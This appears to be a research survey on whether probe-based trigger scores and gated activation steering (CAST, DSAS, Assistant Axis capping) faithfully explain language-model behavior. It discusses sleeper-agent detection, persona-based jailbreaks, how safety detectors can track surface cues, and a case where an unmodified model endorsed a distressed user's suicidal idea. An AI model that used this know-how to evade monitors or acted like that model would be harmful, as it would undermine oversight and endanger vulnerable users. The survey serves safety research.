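# Do intervention trigger scores explain a model's behavior?

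## What a trigger score is, and what would make it a faithful explanation

A trigger score is a number that a small classifier computes from a language model's internal activity, either at one token (usually a word or a piece of one) or over a stretch of text. A safety system uses the score to decide whether to intervene. When the score crosses a threshold, the system may push the model's activity in another direction, make the model refuse, or withhold the output. Developers often display the score as a colored highlight over the text. Readers who see a word turn red just before the system intervenes tend to assume that the word, or whatever the score measures there, is why the model was about to misbehave. That is sometimes right, but the highlight alone can't show whether it is, so researchers have built several tests that help.

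### From activations to a score

A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. The layers also copy information forward from earlier tokens, so a token's activation can contain information beyond the token itself, such as the topic, the operator's instructions, or how far along the answer is.

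A detector, or probe, is a small classifier that reads these vectors. Most are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a typical one to catch invented names, dates and citations. For token number i it takes the activation h_i at a late layer and computes

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

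Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A second model labeled the training data by using web search to check each name and date in thousands of answers. Once trained, the detector runs alongside the original model and scores each token as it is written, with almost no extra computation.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways to find the weights on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate examples with a property from examples without it. The difference-of-means method instead subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it, and scores new text by how far it lies along the resulting direction.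 The two methods' scores are on different scales, and a threshold chosen for one doesn't work for the other, so researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). To score a whole passage, a developer has to pool the tokens by taking the last one, averaging them all, or learning which ones to weight.

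Other trigger scores come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation using a few of many thousands of features. Its builders hope each feature will stand for one concept. The strength of a single feature can serve as the score.

The detector's training also affects what a highlight looks like. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so Obeso and colleagues added a training objective that rewards the detector when at least one token in a false span scores high. A sharp peak on one token may therefore result as much from that objective as from anything that happened in the model at that moment.

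### Gates and highlights

The gate is the rule that turns a score into a decision. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write gate and intervention as one formula:

new h_t = h_t + m_t · α · v

The vector v is a fixed direction, α sets its strength, and m_t is the gate, which is 1 at tokens where the system intervenes and 0 elsewhere. Adding a direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering. Their simplest gate measures how far each activation already points toward the desired behavior and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. They set the threshold to fit a budget, which is the share of tokens the gate may steer. The threshold therefore selects the lowest-ranked tokens, which may not be bad in absolute terms. A budget also allows a comparison with steering the same share of tokens at random. Gates can also trigger actions other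 than steering. In a demonstration by Obeso and colleagues, a high score made the system abstain from answering.

There are sensible reasons to show scores on the screen. A long medical or legal answer mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which ones are false. Obeso and colleagues therefore color each token yellow in proportion to its score and leave anything below 0.4 uncolored. Bajwa and Poesio, whose stated aim is transparency and control, built an interface in which a user can paste a conversation, have any of five probes score each token, and then steer the model along the same kind of direction.

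The color, however, also depends on how the scores are scaled for display. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) presents harmfulness heat maps that rescale the scores in each prompt, separately for each layer, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Every prompt therefore contains a word in full red. Suppose the raw scores in a cake recipe run from 0.01 to 0.03 (invented figures). The word at 0.03 gets the same red as the highest-scoring word in a request for a nerve agent, at 0.95. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would not trigger on the reddest word in the recipe.

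### Three questions behind one highlight

One of Bajwa and Poesio's data sets, which uses a design from earlier work on deception, shows that a highlight can reflect more than the words it marks. Each pair of transcripts contains the same assistant reply, such as the opening of a sentence about the reclassification of Pluto. Only the operator's instructions differ, describing the assistant as honest in one transcript and deceptive in the other. The detectors score only the assistant's words, but three of the five told the held-out pairs apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. A heat map from one of these three would color the words about Pluto in one transcript and leave the same words plain in the other.

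The detector fired because the weighted sum was high. That answer is complete in one sense, but it leaves out the cause a reader cares about, which was a word in the instructions. The detector did not score that word, and the highlight does not mark it.

At that token, the model represents something that differs between an assistant told to deceive and one told to be honest. This could be an intention to complete the sentence falsely, a trace of having read the word "deceptive", or a general sense of playing a villain. These occur together throughout the training data, so we can't tell them apart from a high score on that data.

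Why the model would misbehave depends on what its later layers do with the information, and the detector does not look at those layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A detector can pick up these leftovers very accurately.

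### Faithful and merely plausible

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's reasoning.

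Two of their rules apply to trigger scores. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who could see how the model reached its output would not need one. The second is that agreement with human labels is not evidence of faithfulness, because the labels record what people think the model should have used. A red highlight on the word "bomb" may look right and match the labels, but neither shows how the model reached its output. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, which matters when the highlight comes from the company that sells the monitor.

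Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will always fail on some input. They recommended asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and set of inputs. This is still good advice, but researchers have not yet agreed on a scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies, which can disagree.

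Researchers have had a similar dispute about attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that set how much each input word contributes to a later computation. For years, researchers displayed these weights as heat maps. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review in which the weights fell on "waste", moved them to "was", and got almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so changing them by hand for one review at a time proves little. They also argued that a heat map may offer *an* explanation without being the only one, and found that on some of the data sets a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with learned weights, which made those data sets useless for the argument. The case for detector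 scores as explanations starts out weaker than the case for attention weights, because attention weights help compute the output, whereas a detector's score has no effect on the model until the gate fires.

### Deleting what the highlight marks

The most direct test treats a heat map as a claim about which words mattered, removes those words, and measures what changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets on which human annotators had marked the evidence for each answer, gave the test its usual form. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its original prediction on the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

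comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the highlighted words, its confidence should fall sharply when they are removed and only slightly when they are all that is kept. A good explanation therefore has a high first number and a low second one. For continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the results. They also repeat the tests with random scores, which is essential because deleting half of any text will disturb a model's predictions.

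On film reviews, attention weights gave more plausible but less faithful highlights than LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the human markings (scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME), but removing the words they ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.129 on average, against 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random words.

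A developer testing a trigger score needs to measure both the detector's score and the model's behavior after each deletion, because measuring only the detector's score can lead to the wrong conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt gets a detector score of 0.90, and the model has a 0.80 chance of continuing with something harmful.

| Text given to the model | Detector score | Chance of a harmful continuation |
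|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Without the two highest-scoring tokens | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without two random tokens | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Deleting the two highlighted tokens lowers the detector's score by 0.70, while deleting two random tokens lowers it by 0.02, so the highlight accurately explains the detector. But deleting the highlighted tokens lowers the model's chance of harm by only 0.05, slightly less than the 0.06 from deleting two random tokens. The highlight therefore explains the model no better than a random choice of tokens would. If the chance of harm had dropped to 0.30 in the second row and stayed near 0.74 in the third, there would have been good evidence that the highlight explains the model too.

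A small drop does not prove that the model ignored the marked words. If the prompt states the same request in five ways, deleting one of them will change little, however closely the model attended to it. Such repetition violates what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Most heat maps need this assumption. Deleting words may also leave a text unlike anything in the model's training, so a change in behavior may reflect the oddity of the text. A related benchmark called ROAR addresses this second problem by retraining the model at each level of deletion, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

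### Randomizing the model or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a different suspicion, that some heat maps describe only the input. They studied maps that are supposed to show which pixels drove an image classifier's decision. First, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the map each time. Then they trained a new network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both checks.

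The maps from some popular methods barely changed. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for a network with entirely random weights, and that map resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the prediction, passed the test. For two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, even though the signs of the scores had become meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them.

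The same check also applies to text. A developer can retrain the detector on shuffled labels, or attach it to a copy of the model with random weights, and see whether the same words still get high scores. (For sparse autoencoders, the equivalent is a dictionary of random features.) But the result depends on the test inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the image tests on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed those tests too. When a picture contains a single object, nearly any method will outline it. A prompt with only one alarming word has the same problem, so a fair check needs prompts in which several words could plausibly trigger the detector.

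*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses shuffled labels for another purpose. When a probe predicts a property accurately, the accuracy may come from the model's activations or from the probe itself, which can learn almost anything with enough data. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing the labels. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

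A linear probe predicting parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was marginally more accurate on the real task, but it could have learned nearly any labeling. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

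*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified a flaw in control tasks. They assume that activations cannot contain the answer to a random labeling, but activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its label. A prompting-based probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task, making it appear the least selective of those compared, which contradicted the paper's other evidence about it. Current practice is to design the control around whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a written-out chain of reasoning into another run will help the model. Copies from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still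 beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Trigger scores need the same precaution, because a detector that has only learned to recognize states late in a long answer can appear to detect something more interesting.

### Changing one thing

A counterfactual test changes one feature of the input, keeps the rest, and compares the outcome with what the explanation predicts. If a score measures harmful intent, it should stay high when a neutral synonym replaces a frightening word but the request is still harmful, and the model's behavior should stay the same too. If the request becomes harmless but the frightening word remains, the score should fall and the behavior should change. The informative cases are those where the score and the behavior diverge. If the score follows the word while the behavior follows the request, the score is detecting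 the word rather than harmful intent.

The logic relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a faithful explanation should treat two similar inputs alike where the model does. They note that this is much better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one, since a single bad pair refutes it but no number of good pairs covers every input. The assumption is harder to test on text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so every edit brings in other differences, such as tone, length or frequency. The Pluto transcripts avoid this by keeping the scored words identical, but the drawback is that the label itself appears in the instructions.

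### Intervening on the activations

All the tests so far leave the inside of the model alone or scramble it wholesale. To find out whether the model uses the particular quantity that a detector reads, an experimenter has to change that quantity and watch the output. Ablation removes it. For a detector with direction w, the operation subtracts from the activation its component along w:

new h = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) · w

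After the removal, the detector reads zero along w, and everything at right angles to w is unchanged. If removing w changes the model's behavior and removing a random direction does not, the behavior depends on something in w. Barez and colleagues give two warnings. The model may store the same information in several places, so unchanged behavior does not show that the model did not use the information. The removal may also leave some of the information behind or damage a neighboring concept. A companion method, activation patching, tests for sufficiency by copying the component along w from a run that has the property into a run that lacks it and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

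Steering increases the quantity that ablation removes. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed it as a general test of explanations. If a feature stands for references to Paris, turning it up should make the model mention Paris. They tried this with ten easy topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, on four models. Success varied by feature and by model, strong steering often made the text incoherent, and asking the model in the prompt tended to work better. Probes, which are built to predict, were among the weaker tools for control. Later sections report highly accurate detectors whose directions fail to steer.

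The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter measures. When Bajwa and Poesio pushed a model along a direction for high-stakes situations, its yes-or-no judgment of whether a transcript was high-stakes moved by more than the full gap between the two kinds of transcript. But its written replies hardly changed, moving from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

Comparisons between directions can also depend on how the strengths of the interventions are matched. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to carry grammatical number from one sentence to another, so that the model would come to prefer "are" over "is" or the reverse. It compared a reference intervention with an alternative version. With the two vectors set to equal length, the alternative lost 11 of the reference's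 175 successful switches and gained one on another input. The alternative matched the reference on all 304 inputs when the two were instead set to disturb the model's overall predictions equally. A claim that one direction controls behavior and another does not is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the experimenter held equal.

### Five claims of rising strength

People who read a highlight as an explanation may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one seldom supports another.

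1. **The information is present.** Someone with access to the activations could tell from them whether the property holds. High accuracy on new data supports this, provided the detector also beats a suitable control task.
2. **The detector relied on it.** The score was high because of the property in its name and not because of something that usually accompanies it. Deletions and counterfactual inputs support this when the experimenter records the detector's score.
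3. **Intervening where the score is high works better than intervening at random moments.** The comparison has to keep the direction, the strength and the number of steered tokens the same and vary only the timing.
4. **The model's behavior depends on the scored quantity.** Removing it, or copying it in from another run, changes what the model does, and a random direction of matched strength does not.
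5. **The score explains this particular output.** In this transcript, at these tokens, a different value would have led to a different result.

The claims are ordered by how much each asserts about the model, though the order is not strict. The third can hold while the fourth fails, for instance if high scores happen to fall where the text could continue in several ways and a push in almost any direction would change what follows. Even if the fourth holds on average over a thousand prompts, the fifth can fail for the prompt on the screen, where something else may have caused the same behavior. Only the fifth justifies the ordinary reading of a red word, and it is the hardest to test because it requires intervening on that specific prompt.

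The first claim alone can justify running a gate. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appears. The detector used a difference-of-means direction from generic question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. It detected triggered behavior with an AUROC above 99 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that it worked because activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them, which would not require the model to represent its own behavior as dangerous.

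## Refusal and persona gates: separate directions or one shared direction

A system that steers a model only when a score crosses a threshold can read the score along one direction and steer along another, or use the same direction for both. If the directions differ, a successful intervention shows that the steering works, but not whether the quantity the score measures affects the model's behavior. Using one direction for both means that every intervention changes that quantity, so the intervention can also test whether the quantity affects behavior.

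### Conditional Activation Steering

An early design with two directions is Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Other researchers had already found that adding a certain direction to a model's activations makes it refuse, but it then refuses harmless requests too. CAST adds the direction only for prompts of a chosen kind:

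new h = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The behavior vector v produces the refusal, and α sets its strength. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt to refuse. The term proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way regardless of their lengths. The function f is the gate. In its basic form it equals 1 when the similarity is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With a little algebra, the similarity between h and its own projection reduces to the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so an activation that points along c gets the same score as one that points equally strongly against it. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, tanh, to make the results more predictable.)

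Lee and colleagues computed both vectors by subtracting the overall mean from the averaged activations and taking the first principal component, which is the direction along which the examples vary most. For the behavior vector v, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, such as a request to explain dark matter followed by either "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me". They averaged the activations over the openings only, so v reflects how answers begin. For the condition vector c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged these activations over the whole prompt, so c reflects what prompts are about.

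A grid search then sets the gate by trying combinations of layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) and keeping the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of triggering prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that trigger. The resulting gates differ a lot between models. Zephyr's triggers when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558, while Hermes 2 Pro's triggers when the similarity at layer 7 is *below* 0.048. Three of the seven models ended up with a "below" rule, so in those models harmful prompts line up less with the "harmful" vector than harmless ones do. The similarity score can therefore help separate the two sets of prompts, but it doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is. In those three models, a heat map that colored high scores red would mark the harmless prompts.

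CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds v at later layers for every token of the answer (in Hermes 2 Pro, at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24). Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | Unmodified | v added to every prompt | CAST |
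|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

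The condition vector works well as a gate. Hermes 2 Pro went from refusing a fifth of the harmful prompts to refusing five-sixths, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. The counts are somewhat rough, because a response counted as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal". An answer that complied but warned that the act was illegal would have counted as a refusal. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and tone as well as in harm, so the test does not show which of these differences the condition vector responds to.

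### What the score causes

Suppose a user asks Hermes 2 Pro, running with CAST, for insults to use on a relative, and it refuses. If the unmodified model would have answered, the score caused the refusal. We know this without an experiment because the engineers built the system to add v when the score is on one side of the threshold and to leave the model unchanged otherwise.

The unmodified Hermes 2 Pro would write the same insults whether or not someone computed a similarity score at layer 7, so the score can't cause them. The score explains why the intervention triggers, but not why the model would misbehave without it.

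Even the claim that the score explains the refusal can be wrong for a particular prompt. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 80.7 percent of the harmful prompts without CAST and 86.7 percent with it. The model would have refused most of the prompts it refused with CAST anyway, so a display that attributed each refusal to the score would usually be wrong.

Lee and colleagues showed that an engineer can freely choose what the score does. Reversing the comparison makes the system add the refusal vector to harmless prompts instead of harmful ones. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it removes refusals from a chosen category. They also built versions that refuse everything except one topic. The version that allowed only hate speech refused requests in categories that weren't used to build its condition vector, including gambling, financial advice and malware. That system refuses a question about investments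 because the question isn't hateful. This accurately explains the refusal, but it doesn't explain what might be wrong with giving financial advice.

CAST changes activations only along v, so its success shows that v produces refusals but does not test the role of the condition vector c. The system would refuse the same prompts if an outside filter flagged them instead. Unlike an outside filter, c is applied to the model's own activations, and later layers may use the activations' component along c. Ablating c in the unmodified model would test whether they do.

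The refusal rates also suggest that whatever c detects does not determine what the model does, since a triggering score can accompany compliance in one model and refusal in another. A condition vector worked in all seven models, although the unmodified models refused anywhere from 19.3 to 80.7 percent of harmful prompts. The clearest case is NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had removed the model's refusal direction and then trained it further. Without CAST, it answered about three-quarters of the harmful prompts. Yet its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts well enough that, with CAST, it refused 83.3 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.0 percent of the harmless ones.

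### From prompts to tokens and neurons

Later methods apply gates to smaller units, such as individual tokens. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier at each layer on the averaged activations of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. As the model runs, the classifier gives each token a value between 0 and 1, which sets the fraction of the full steering change applied to that token. Under the same limits on lost fluency and knowledge, standard steering lowered the toxicity of a small Qwen model from 25.5 to 13.7 percent, CAST to 11.5 percent, and standard steering with DSAS to 8.6 percent.

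Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also present the gate as an interpretability aid that pinpoints which tokens require steering. They compared its values with human markings of the toxic words in 2,000 online comments. Within toxic comments, the gate ranked marked tokens above unmarked ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76, which they describe as preferential rather than exact localization. This result shows agreement with human labels, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, is not evidence of faithfulness. Testing whether a token requires steering would involve comparing the effect of steering it with the effect of steering other tokens. DSAS also steers at many layers, so a classifier at a late layer receives activations that the system has already changed, and its score in the heat maps partly reflects those earlier interventions. A fall in toxicity doesn't show that the gate has identified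 the right tokens either. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added overwhelming noise to the training activations, the classifiers gave every token about 0.5, and the system still performed like ordinary steering at half strength.

In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) steer single neurons, meaning individual numbers within an activation. Their system steers a neuron only if its values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples and its current value is more probable under the toxic ones. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic with no steering, 3.52 percent with DSAS, and 0.48 percent with DSAS plus these two conditions. Fereidouni and colleagues reason that steering a neuron that carries no information about a concept cannot suppress that concept, but some of their results cast doubt on this. When they steered the same model away from concepts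 such as "baby" and "church", restricting CAST to the informative neurons left more of the concept in the text (69.9 percent of the original level, against 64.7 percent without the restriction), and the same happened with DSAS. A neuron may influence the output even if its values don't differ between the two sets of examples.

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MAT-STEER, which trains a gate and a steering vector together for each attribute, such as bias or truthfulness. Training rewards changes that make the activations of bad answers resemble those of good ones, and it penalizes large gate values. A high gate value on a word therefore means that steering there helped meet the training objective, which is different from measuring how biased the word is. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a truthfulness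 test from 49.9 to 61.9 percent.

These gates record the intervention in much more detail, including which numbers the system changed, at which token, and by how much. They do not change the argument about causes, because a gate on a token or a neuron has no more effect in the unmodified model than a gate on a prompt.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses one direction both to measure a model's state and to intervene on it. Developers train chat models to play a helpful character, the Assistant, but a model can also play other characters, and a long conversation may lead it to switch to one. This direction, the axis, is meant to measure how far the model has moved away from the Assistant.

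To build it, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and wrote five instructions for each. They had the model answer 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and collected another 1,200 from the model behaving normally. A second model checked whether each answer really played the role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that passed, and then computed

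v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

The axis is a difference-of-means direction, computed separately at each layer. It resembles the direction along which the roles differ most from one another. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models studied (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). This makes it less likely that the axis is an accident of how Lu and colleagues defined it.

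The intervention, called activation capping, follows the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap is a floor. Take an invented activation of two numbers, h = (1, −2), with v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and τ = 2. The projection is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is 3 below the floor. The minimum is therefore −3, and the rule adds 3v to give (2.8, 0.4). The new projection is 1.68 + 0.32 = 2, exactly at the floor, and the part of h at right angles to v is the same as before. If the projection had been 3.5, the minimum would have been 0 and nothing would have changed. CAST adds a push of fixed strength once its gate opens, but here the push equals the shortfall, so the score sets both whether the system acts and how strongly.

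To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 projections from role-playing and normal answers and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. It is also close to the default Assistant's average projection, so many activations in ordinary answers should fall slightly below τ and receive a small push even when nothing has gone wrong.

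Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, at every token. The plots of models drifting away from the Assistant instead show projections at a middle layer, averaged over each reply, so they don't show the scores that determined when the system intervened.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of these prompts, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, which would still leave at least a quarter of the prompts with a harmful answer. Capping did not hurt scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following,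 general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved them slightly. Because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same prompts and benchmarks, results on new ones may be a little worse.

### Does moving along the axis change behavior?

The system acts on the same quantity it scores, so these results are direct evidence about whether the model's behavior depends on that quantity. Separate steering experiments gave consistent results. Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked them who they were. When told to be a debugger, unmodified Qwen replied that its name was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it called itself C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. All three models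 took on new identities more often as the steering grew stronger.

Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers less common, usually without an outright refusal. For example, Llama playing an eco-extremist recommended vandalism and cyberattacks before steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators afterwards. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, but these prompts already got harmful answers most of the time, so the rate had little room to rise. Steering away on the bare questions, which almost never got harmful answers, would have been a better test of whether leaving the Assistant persona is enough to produce them.

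Successful steering also does not prove that a low projection caused the harmful behavior. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, adding a large amount of "Assistant" to every activation might make a model cautious whatever caused the harmful behavior. Capping is better evidence than ordinary steering because it only restores the projection to a normal level and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

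The evidence would be stronger if the capping experiments had included random directions as a control. Lu and colleagues capped only one other direction, the one along which the roles vary most. Capping it reduced harmful answers less than capping the Assistant Axis did, which suggests that the exact direction matters. But the two directions are similar, so the comparison can't show what capping an unrelated direction would do. Editing 8 or 16 consecutive layers at every token is a substantial disturbance, and these prompts depend on the model keeping up an elaborate character. Some of the benefit might come from disrupting that character in any way. The intact benchmark scores are evidence against general damage, but they don't measure how well the model keeps up a role. A fair control would cap random directions at the same layers and change the activations by the same amount. Using the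 same percentile would not be enough, because a jailbreak may hardly move the projection onto a random direction, in which case the cap would do very little.

The projection is also only loosely related to harm. Lu and colleagues had the model play one of the 275 roles while answering an innocent question, then asked it a harmful one. They tested 2,750 such openings, each followed by 440 harmful questions. The projection during the opening correlated with the later rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation between openings. The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, not which character it has moved towards. The roles "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

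Projections near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers, so a high projection is fairly reassuring. A low one is much harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues think a low projection makes harmful traits possible, which fits the data better than saying it produces them. It isn't necessary for harm either, because roughly two-fifths of the harmful answers remained when the system kept the projection above the floor at the capped layers.

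The user's messages may explain part of the correlation in real conversations. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, which explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The messages that moved it away also give a model more opportunity to do harm. For example, a reply can encourage someone's isolation only if that person has talked about withdrawing from others. A despairing message could therefore both lower the projection and lead to a harmful reply, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

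Replaying conversations with capping addresses this, because the user's messages stay the same and only the activations change. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and finally wrote about leaving the world behind, and the unmodified model endorsed the idea. In the capped replay, it recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The common cause was present both times, so it can't explain the difference. This comes closer to explaining a particular output than any other evidence on the axis. But the system capped every token from the first reply onwards, so changes in earlier replies may have contributed as much to the better ending as the activations at the end. To test whether the low score on the final reply explains that reply, an experimenter would have to keep the earlier conversation unchanged, cap only the final reply,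 and compare repeated samples with those from capping a random direction by the same amount.

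## Toxicity and reasoning gates compared with random timing

A random-timing control tests whether the timing of an intervention matters. It steers the same share of tokens as the gate, in the same way, but the tokens are chosen at random. Capping a random direction would instead test whether the direction matters. If a gate beats the random-timing control, it selects tokens where steering works unusually well. If it only matches the control, its score may still track something real, but steering at the tokens it selected worked no better than steering at random ones.

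### What chance alone achieves

Comparing a gated system with the unmodified model can't show whether the gate's timing matters. Fereidouni and colleagues list seven methods, including CAST and DSAS, that use a condition vector, probe or controller to set when or how strongly to steer. Any of them could beat the unmodified model because steering at arbitrary moments also helps.

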